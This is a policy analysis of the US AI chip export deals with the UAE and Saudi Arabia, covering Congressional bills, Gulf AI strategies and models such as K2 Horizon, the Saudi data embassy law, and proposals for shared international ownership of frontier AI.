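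The long-term case for selling is harder to test because CFR's estimate stops in 2027. If Huawei catches up later, customers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips may be reluctant to switch, so an early sale could be worth more than its price. But the evidence on Huawei's supply also strengthens an argument against the deals as Washington made them, because a buyer with no second supplier will accept stiffer conditions. Lawfare suggests that the United States could have asked Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, for example, though it considers a complete break with Chinese AI unrealistic.

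### American operators on foreign soil

Early opposition in Congress was mostly about China obtaining the technology through the Gulf. On 19 May 2025 eight Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and their leader, Chuck Schumer, asked the administration to reconsider, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025). They said the agreements lacked guardrails against diversion. Sacks answered in The National (2025) that diversion is "easily addressed with a security agreement" and that AI hardware is too big to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. In March 2026 he added that Iran would hardly be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China.

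Neither reply deals with spying. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University points out that technology can leak without the host's consent, and that advanced systems in the Gulf will attract foreign intelligence services. The inference from Iran's attacks is also weak, since Iran had reasons to strike a US partner regardless of who was renting that partner's computers.

Republican critics have tended to ask for conditions on the deals rather than their cancellation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick a security framework for chip sales to the UAE, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). An opinion article in the Washington Examiner proposed writing location checks on chips into the Saudi and Emirati deals, and requiring large buyers to cut ownership ties with China.

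Schumer objected to the campus's location as well as its security, writing that the plan "could undermine building the AI future in America". Critics could also point to an unnamed administration official, quoted in the law and policy journal Just Security soon after the Gulf visit, who said that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE. This now looks unlikely, because OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, is about twice as powerful as Stargate UAE and the Emiratis may split up the rest of their campus. The objection would be stronger if the full 5 gigawatts went ahead and American projects ran late.

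The administration answers worries about location by saying that Americans will run the data centres. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement of the campus, Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers". He also wrote on X that Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they worked with approved operators, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

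The administration has since gone further than that assurance suggested. It approved chips for G42 and Humain themselves in November 2025, and in July 2026 it let the UAE's ministries and armed forces import them without a licence. An article in Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. G42 could count as an approved operator under Lutnick's wording, but letting a foreign defence ministry import the chips is hard to reconcile with a promise that American companies would run everything.

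Even when an American company operates a data centre, the host government controls the land, electricity supply, permits and police. Critics fear that this would give an autocratic government leverage over the United States. If OpenAI came to depend on Abu Dhabi for a large share of its computing capacity, the UAE could delay the site's permits or limit its power to seek concessions from Washington on other issues. For now, the Gulf depends more on the United States than the reverse, because it hosts only a small share of American companies' computing power and its data centres will need new American chips every few years.

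The UAE has other ways to gain influence, however, as the July rule shows. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists among the reasons for the rule the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Just Security adds that disputes inside the administration had held up the promised chips, and that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated. The rule lifted the restrictions, as a wartime partner had wanted. Supporters can fairly say that alliances are meant to work this way. But officials considered more than the risks of each shipment, and they could do so again when G42's approval comes up for renewal.

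### Whether Gulf power adds to American capacity

Supporters of the deals also argue that a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not replace one in Texas, because the one in Texas would have had no electricity. American developers often wait years for a grid connection, while the UAE can offer gas, nuclear and solar power, free land and state money.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), took the opposite view during the 2025 debate over chip exports. ARI published his argument that the world is short of chips, so "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use".

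The argument for the deals holds when American sites are short of power, and the argument against them holds when chips are short. If Nvidia can make 100 chips and American sites have power for only 80, the other 20 sit idle unless they go abroad, so a Gulf site adds to the computing capacity in use. If American sites have power for 120, all 100 chips could run at home, and each one sent to the Gulf means one fewer in the United States. Conditions vary by company and by month, and a developer in Virginia may be short of power while a competitor in Texas is short of chips.

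Evidence from the largest sites suggests that power has not been an absolute barrier. OpenAI's site at Abilene was due to add 0.9 gigawatts between the spring and the end of 2026, enough to power more than five times the 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain. Abilene had a head start, but building in the Gulf has not been a quick way to avoid American delays. Stargate UAE should reach its first gigawatt more than a year after Abilene does, and Iranian drones and missiles have made construction in the region harder.

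New chips also do more work with the same amount of power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. If so, 1 gigawatt of Rubin chips in Texas would do more work than 5 gigawatts of Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi. Developers would no doubt still want more electricity, since demand for computing has grown with every improvement. But a company short of power gains more from getting the newest chips early than from moving its older ones overseas, and Carson wants to keep early supplies of the newest chips at home.

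The UAE has promised to match its campus with equal capacity in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that American power is so scarce that 5 gigawatts have to go to Abu Dhabi. If the United States can power another 5 gigawatts at home, a shortage of electricity was not the reason to build in the Gulf. The promise is consistent with a shortage only if Emirati money also pays for new American power plants and grid connections, and the published summaries mention no such requirement.

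The supporters' case is stronger on money than on electricity. Large data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, and the Gulf's sovereign funds can invest that much without an early return. Nvidia made the financial argument when it answered the Senate Democrats, saying the deals would raise tax revenue and build AI infrastructure in the United States, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. A Gulf campus can also serve nearby customers, whether or not American sites are short of electricity.

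The Gulf sites probably add some computing capacity and take some from American buyers. Sites add capacity if they serve local customers or use money that would not otherwise have gone into data centres. But any frontier chips they receive while American buyers are waiting for Nvidia to fill their orders are chips those buyers could have used.

### Chips now, investment later

Critics also object that the chips ship over the first few years, while the UAE's unenforceable investment pledge runs over ten. When the administration loosened the rules in July 2026, BIS said the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but did not say how much the UAE had spent.

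The July rule also weakened the tactic of holding back licences until the UAE made concrete investment plans, which seemed to work in 2025. The eight listed American companies no longer submit applications that Commerce could delay. Commerce can still use the April 2027 expiry of G42's approval as a deadline. The repeated need for new chips also gives Washington some leverage, though threatening to cut off the UAE would now hurt Microsoft and OpenAI too.

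Democrats object that the UAE received this upgrade without proving that it had met earlier conditions. The Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, complains in a letter that Commerce gave no evidence that the country had fully ended its cooperation with China on AI. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026) connects the decision with the Trump family's business ties to Gulf investors. The Federal Register notice defends the decision on the first point by calling the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noting that BIS has an enforcement officer in the country. This defence addresses goods passing through Emirati ports, but not the letter's complaint about joint work with Chinese companies.

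### Bills in Congress

The chip bills that have come closest to passing Congress are aimed at China and would affect the Gulf only indirectly. The GAIN AI Act, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, was the main attempt in 2025. It would have made chip sellers offer their products to American buyers first, in line with Carson's argument about scarcity. According to ExecutiveGov, an exporter seeking a licence would have had to give at least 15 business days' public notice, prefer domestic buyers who could complete the purchase within 15 days, and certify that no comparable American order remained unfilled.

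The Senate included the bill in its draft of the annual defence act, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Sacks urged Republican senators to remove the bill, and the administration feared that it would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Some analysts agreed with the White House. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that the bill would revive key features of the diffusion rule. Congress left the bill out of the final defence act. The version Banks introduced in November 2025 covered only countries under an American arms embargo, according to a page from the Office of Sen. Banks (2026), so it would not have given American buyers priority over G42 or Humain.

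In 2026 supporters of tighter controls regrouped around three other bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, cut from two years during negotiations. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centres abroad.
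- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March and a wider set of export control bills in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). By July all three were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). The bills' chances of passing improved in November, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned for eleven days because of the reports. House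 Speaker Mike Johnson then said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Nvidia has also changed its public position. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia had promised days before the hearing to support limits set by Congress. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on the day of the hearing to attach all three bills to the defence act. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed and that the final text was expected within days. As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills was law.

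The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most. The House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on any covered chip exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The quoted passage makes no exception for trusted partners, so it would restore a check on chips that the UAE can now import without a licence. That check could be light, since periodic audits would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move hardware beforehand.

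The other two bills would affect the Gulf deals less directly. The remote access provision in the AI Overwatch Act would affect a Gulf data centre with Chinese customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the bill would also speed up exports to allies and partners, which could help Humain if Saudi Arabia qualified. The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to expand chip production, which would further weaken the argument that Huawei could take over the Gulf market.

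As described, none of these measures would cap the number of chips going to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In the opening statement at the December hearing, Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were using American chips remotely, but did not mention the Gulf (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

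That may change in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Warren, who has criticized the Gulf deals from the beginning, is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and would normally become its chair. The committee oversees export controls, and G42's approval expires three months after Democrats take control.

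## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia want from the deals

Emirati and Saudi leaders present the chip deals as part of long-standing plans for life after oil. In 2015 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, told a conference that the UAE would celebrate the day it shipped its last barrel of oil, if it had invested well by then. In 2017 the UAE made Omar Al Olama the world's first minister for AI, and its national strategy aims to make the country a leader in AI by 2031. Al Olama often argues for moving quickly by pointing to the Ottoman Empire, which restricted printing in Arabic script for more than two centuries. He thinks the region fell behind as a result.

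Saudi Arabia's AI plans are part of Vision 2030, the programme it adopted in 2016 to diversify its economy. Its 2020 national AI strategy set targets for 2030 that included 20,000 specialists and about $20 billion of investment. In March 2026 the cabinet declared a "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and regulators have since issued many policies and drafts, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

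Both governments hope to earn money by renting out computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would cost $37.9 billion. To recover that in five years, the owner would need to earn about $7.6 billion a year above running costs. That figure is on the high side because the buildings last longer than that. But unlike an oilfield, which can produce for decades, the chips may need replacing after five years, so much of the rent would go back to Nvidia.

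The UAE and Saudi Arabia also want other countries to depend on them for AI. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, aims to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider of AI computing after the United States and China, and G42's chief says the UAE will export AI services. Security is probably a motive too, since both countries are within range of Iranian missiles and foreign customers would have a reason to care about their safety.

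The third aim is to gain the skill to build AI. When the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released its newest models in September 2026, its president, Eric Xing, described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it" (MBZUAI, 2026).

### Where the Emirati and Saudi aims differ

The UAE has only about a million citizens, roughly a tenth of its residents, and more capital than it can use at home. Saudi Arabia has about 20 million citizens, most of them under 30, and needs to create jobs for them. The UAE therefore invests abroad more readily than Saudi Arabia does. In February 2025 it agreed to finance a data centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt in France, and MGX buys stakes in American AI companies.

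The Saudi government would rather have the companies come to the kingdom. Since 2024 its agencies have generally withheld contracts from foreign companies that have no regional headquarters there. *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, met OpenAI, Dell and venture capital firms in California in September 2026, partly to connect Saudi start-ups with foreign expertise. An Arab News article from the same week summarizes the Saudi offer in its title, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

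Saudi Arabia starts from a small base. Its data centres of all kinds had 68 megawatts of capacity in 2021 and about 440 in 2025, according to *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026), which is growth of nearly 60 per cent a year. At that rate, the whole country would reach 6 gigawatts, the capacity Humain alone is planning, in about 2031. Amazon and Humain expect to offer up to 50 megawatts in their "AI Zone" by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). That is enough to power about 21,000 GB300s, or a larger number of Amazon's own chips, which draw less power.

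The two countries also organise the work differently. In Saudi Arabia, one company, Humain, is meant to build data centres, develop models and sell applications. The UAE divides these jobs among G42, MGX, a university and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre. Researchers in the UAE give many of their models away.

### Models made in the Gulf

Gulf institutions have released language models since 2023. The table lists each model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.

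| Model | Developer | Released | Size | Result the developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | G42, MBZUAI and the US chip maker Cerebras | August 2023; Jais 2 in December 2025 | 13; Jais 2 has 70 | First version led open models in Arabic |
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 | Ahead of Meta's Llama 2 |
| ALLaM | Saudi Data and AI Authority, later Humain | 2024; version for Humain's chatbot in August 2025 | Up to 70; chatbot version 34 | Leading scores on several Arabic tests |
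| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | Up to 34 | Level with models twice its size |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 | About 91% on a 2024 mathematics competition |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | 70 | Ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 | First or second among five open models on most agent and coding tests |

Several of these models depended on foreign work. TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and the Saudi developers started most of the early ALLaM models from Llama 2. The university built K2 Think by giving Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, further training in reasoning (*K2-Think*, 2025). Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed K2 Think's results, partly because some test questions had been in the training data.

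The university then trained its own base model from scratch. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A new version of K2 Think, built on that model, followed in January 2026, and G42 and its partners called it a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty" (MBZUAI, 2026).

K2 Horizon, the newest, is a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares this model with four other open models and with lower-priced commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 65.3 on a test of office-style tasks with software tools, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 71.6. It did much worse on hard science, scoring 8.6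 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, against 22.9 for Terra and 20.9 for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

The smaller models have had mixed results against Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 72.4 per cent of the problems on a well-known programming test, compared with 50.8 per cent for a slightly larger Qwen model. But the 32-billion version scored below a smaller Qwen model on nearly every test in the university's own comparison.

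The flagship, K2 Horizon 375B, scores well below the best models in outside testing. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models by a combined score, gave it 47 points at launch, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's best model ranked third that week with 62. The index has since become harder, and K2 Horizon now scores 31 (Artificial Analysis, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, and their developers have released stronger models since. At least five open Chinese models also scored higher than 31.

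This is still fast progress for a laboratory that opened in May 2025. Few institutions outside the United States and China have trained a model of this quality from scratch, and the university has published far more of its method than most. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) found the advertised training data locked the day after the launch, but by November the developers listed 21.6 terabytes of data and 380 intermediate versions of the models for download.

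How Emirati the achievement is depends on what one counts. The laboratory has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its engineers trained the models on Nvidia H200s and copied the basic dimensions of three of the six from Qwen3. Cornelißen also noticed that the model descriptions listed English as the only supported language, except for the smallest model, which also listed Chinese. The models may well handle Arabic, but the university did not promise that they would. K2-V2's non-English data, by contrast, focused on Arabic, and its developers designed its vocabulary for both English and Arabic.

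### Ties with China and purchases from several suppliers

China is the largest trading partner of both countries, and neither government wants to choose between it and the United States. The UAE has given up more, since G42 cut its Chinese ties. In 2024 a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Aramco has also run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its own data centre. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia held its main technology conference, LEAP, abroad for the first time, in Hong Kong. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia connects AI ecosystems between East and West, says minister* (2026) describes the event as part of an effort to strengthen partnerships across Asia.

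Chinese models are a better hedge than Chinese chips. Huawei had few chips to offer the Gulf, but anyone can download Qwen or GLM for free, and neither Beijing nor Washington can take back a copy already in Riyadh. The university in Abu Dhabi, for example, built the first K2 Think on Qwen. The Gulf would still need chips to run such a model for millions of people. Whether these ties endanger American technology depends on the security conditions in the deals.

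Both countries also spread their chip purchases across several suppliers. Humain has deals with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Qualcomm and Groq, and G42 has worked for years with Cerebras. This protects the buyers if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of chips. It protects them much less from the US government, because all these companies are American and the same export rules cover their advanced chips.

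### The Saudi data embassy law

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, so Estonia could keep copies of its state records abroad in case of an attack or disaster. Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said at Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May.

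The draft law has three kinds of hub. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that a foreign government alone would operate a private hub. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the guest country's law and could also serve other customers. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve customers whose data came under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) notes that the arrangement would cover a foreign entity's applications and infrastructure as well as its data.

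Suppose France kept health records in a private hub near Riyadh. A French court, but not a Saudi one, could order their release. France would have a written guarantee from Saudi Arabia, while Saudi Arabia has none from the United States about future chips. But France's guarantee would depend on Saudi Arabia's willingness to respect it, since the building would stand on Saudi land and use Saudi electricity.

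Supporters see data embassies as a way to spread control over AI. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* presents them as a counterweight to the influence of a few large technology companies. Analysts suggested a more practical motive to Computer Weekly in 2025, which was that the law might help the kingdom obtain chips that the United States was restricting. It would not do so automatically, because a server in Riyadh would still fall under country group D:4 in US export controls even if French law governed it. Washington might be more comfortable with a hub under American law, but it approved Humain's first chips without one.

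The law would take effect 60 days after its publication in the official gazette, which Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* forecast for early 2026. In June, however, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the law as a draft still under review. There is no sign of a final text since then, or of a country that has agreed to become the first guest.

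### Whether hosting builds skills at home

Officials in both countries expect data centres to bring expertise as well as rent. That may happen, but there is little evidence of it so far.

A large data centre needs thousands of builders for a few years and then perhaps a few hundred permanent staff. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have published how many of its citizens work, or will work, at the new sites.

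There is more to report on training, though most of it is still promised. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 Saudis in cloud computing and AI, and Microsoft has promised to train a million people in the UAE by 2027. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents. Such courses can make a civil service more productive, but using AI agents well is very different from building a model. The courses also do not depend on hosting, since a country could run them while renting its computing from abroad.

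Technology transfer would mean that local engineers learned to do what the American tenants do. None of the published terms requires OpenAI, Microsoft or Nvidia to share model weights, chip designs or training methods. The K2 Horizon project suggests why renting out a data hall may teach less than supporters hope. During the main training run of the project's flagship model, the error rate repeatedly jumped without much warning, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved version 40 times. People learn to handle such problems by running the training themselves. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI's staff would get that experience, while G42's would learn to build and supply a very large site. G42 could sell that skill elsewhere, but it would not be enough to train a successor to K2.

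MBZUAI released K2 Horizon before any hall at Stargate UAE was confirmed to be running, which also suggests that hosting data centres does not explain what the Gulf has achieved. The university had state money, researchers from several countries and enough time on Nvidia chips. The deals could help with chip time if local researchers received a share of the new capacity.

That share need not be large. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and the flagship saw about 17 trillion tokens. The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42 equal about 87,500 H100s, which might run at 40 per cent of their top speed:

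- 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations
- 87,500 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 2.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 69,000 seconds, or 19 hours

The developers used much more computing than this figure, because they also ran experiments, repeated failed stretches of training and used other models to write about 10 trillion tokens of training text. But even at ten times the figure, G42's approved chips could do the work in eight days. The published terms do not reserve even that much computing for Emirati universities or start-ups. G42 may assign them some of its own chips, since it has worked with MBZUAI before. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has not said how much of the capacity in its October plan local researchers will get.

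## Client relationship or first stage of shared ownership

Whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia are clients or future part-owners depends on who has which rights over the chips and buildings, and whether those rights last. The number of chips in the two states does not settle the question, because the chips and buildings would look the same in either case.

### The client reading

In a client relationship, the host provides land, electricity and money while the United States keeps the power to refuse. Research on "compute sovereignty" helps explain how a country could end up in that position. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI computing a country has on its territory and the nationalities of the data centre owners and chip suppliers. It covers nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*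 reports that the researchers counted 225 clusters of data centres, of which only 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had the equipment to train AI models.

The study covers public cloud services rather than the Gulf deals, but its questions also apply to Stargate UAE. The UAE would score well on territory, badly on supply, and fairly well on ownership, since G42 will probably own the chips.

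Chip supply matters more as the campus grows. A 1-gigawatt site has room for about 417,000 GB300s. If chips last five years, the owner must replace about 83,000 a year to maintain capacity, which is more than the 70,000 that the US Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. A 5-gigawatt campus would need 417,000 a year. Later chips will each draw more power, so fewer may be needed, but the owner would still have to replace the whole stock. The more the UAE spends on land, halls and power stations, the more it stands to lose if Washington stops approving new chips.

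Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) treats the deals as the latest form of a relationship that began in 1933, when Standard Oil of California entered Saudi Arabia. After the 2008 financial crisis, Gulf sovereign funds supplied Silicon Valley with capital but brought little technology home. The article argues that Gulf rulers bet on American AI more because of the region's established place in an American-led order than because of the quality of Nvidia's chips. It also finds them impressively able to combine subordination to American companies with their own investments in data centres, models and applications.

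The comparison with oil, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) also makes, is less encouraging for the Gulf than it first appears. A government that took over an oilfield still had the oil, but one that took over a hall full of Nvidia chips would soon need new ones and have no supplier.

American companies sell products meant to ease this worry. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls the business "sovereignty as a service" and quotes the Nvidia chief executive's slogan that every country needs sovereign AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. It found that the products increase a country's control over its computing, data and locally run models, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers. OpenAI for Countries, the programme behind Stargate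 UAE, is one such offer. An Emirati ministry could keep its records in Abu Dhabi under Emirati law and still need an American company for the model that processes them.

The usual reply is that every country depends on others for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country can be fully self-sufficient in it. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the researchers behind the three questions, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* that Britain might keep relying on American cloud companies and manage the dependence politically. Even Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly store secrets with Amazon.

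Not every country that depends on American chips is a client. The Netherlands needs them, but the companies that make them need Dutch lithography machines, so each side could hurt the other. The United States could replace the Gulf's money, electricity and building sites at a higher price, but the Gulf has no other source for the chips.

A July 2026 Just Security article reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who gave way. It argues that Washington gave up control over computing capacity, one of its most valuable assets, with no visible new commitment on security or China in return. G42 could now buy millions of chips. The article also warns that the decision may not outlast a change of leadership in Washington. The US government can still end the extensive access that the UAE has gained.

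Emirati ambitions also complicate the client picture. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer says his country wants to produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, but calls this the national bet most likely to fail. If it succeeded, the UAE would be both a client of the United States and a supplier to its neighbours.

### From access to ownership

On the more hopeful reading, the deals are an early version of a bargain in which states accept rules in exchange for access and later gain a share in the institution that makes them. The proposals that support this reading are mostly about other countries, so their authors should not be counted as supporters of the Gulf deals.

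*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the best-known of these proposals, was published ten months before Trump's visit to the Gulf and does not mention the region. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states that commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members, and stopping outsiders from undercutting the rules. Members would negotiate common safety standards and check one another's compliance, with help from an international body. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it access to advanced chips and models.

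A new member would first receive benefits such as cheaper use of models, reserved computing capacity, training for its own people, or cash. O'Keefe suggests that as cooperation on export controls became more important, members might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful among them. Those procedures would give members a say in the rules, but not ownership of the chips or models. O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state break the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. But if a state must give these up when it leaves, it does not fully own them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that access will grow into ownership.

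*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing money. The last includes giving countries equity in AI companies, a more direct route to shared ownership because it would make them part-owners immediately. But the paper concentrates on low- and middle-income countries, defined as those with national income of up to $14,005 per person, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are well above that threshold. A footnote, written before the deals, lists the UAE as one of several countries whose companies are pursuing frontier AI.

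Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to force policies on a weaker one. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the spread of technology through markets. By that distinction, the Gulf deals are mostly market transactions with political conditions attached. The Gulf states pay full price, and the published terms don't oblige the United States to share anything later.

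Other proposals are built around an institution from the start. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems with its members' pooled resources. States could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states with certified safety rules be allowed to import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could then train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Because chip licences and places in the project would belong to the same system, a state that entered as a customer would at least have a possible route to joining the project.

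### Forethought's proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan for joint ownership in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan does not mention the Gulf deals.

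The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to other governments and to companies. Governments would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies would receive profits but no votes.

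With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but would need partners to pass them.

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then pass the two-thirds mark by itself, and the second condition, the need for five other founders, would be the only limit on it.

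A Gulf state could in principle buy into this project as a non-founding member, and money would not be the obstacle. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members split that cost in proportion to their equity, a 5 per cent share would cost $50 billion, less than 4 per cent of what the UAE has pledged to the American economy. Any country with more than 1 per cent would have a seat on the board.

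In return, the buyer would give up independent work at the frontier. Members would need approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The main run for the largest K2 Horizon model took about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so the university in Abu Dhabi could continue its present work. But Stargate UAE, at its full projected size and running at 40 per cent of its top speed, could pass the limit in about 15 days. A country with a site like that would be giving up a real option, and might be able to use it in bargaining.

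The greater difficulty is persuading Washington. Forethought proposes that a small group of democracies first agree among themselves and then bargain together, using their control of essential chipmaking equipment and materials. The Gulf has no such control, but it could help with the cost, which MacAskill expects to matter more to American leaders if they do not foresee a sudden leap in AI. He also stresses that the United States would give up relatively little under the plan. This suggests that Washington might agree, but also that the Gulf should not expect much influence.

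### Four tests

Four questions separate a client from a part-owner:

- Does the partner have a vote on which models developers train and deploy?
- Do its rights survive an American objection?
- Do those rights grow on an agreed schedule?
- Can other states join on terms they know in advance?

The answer could differ between the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships vary significantly in how much operational control Americans have and how much sovereignty the host keeps.

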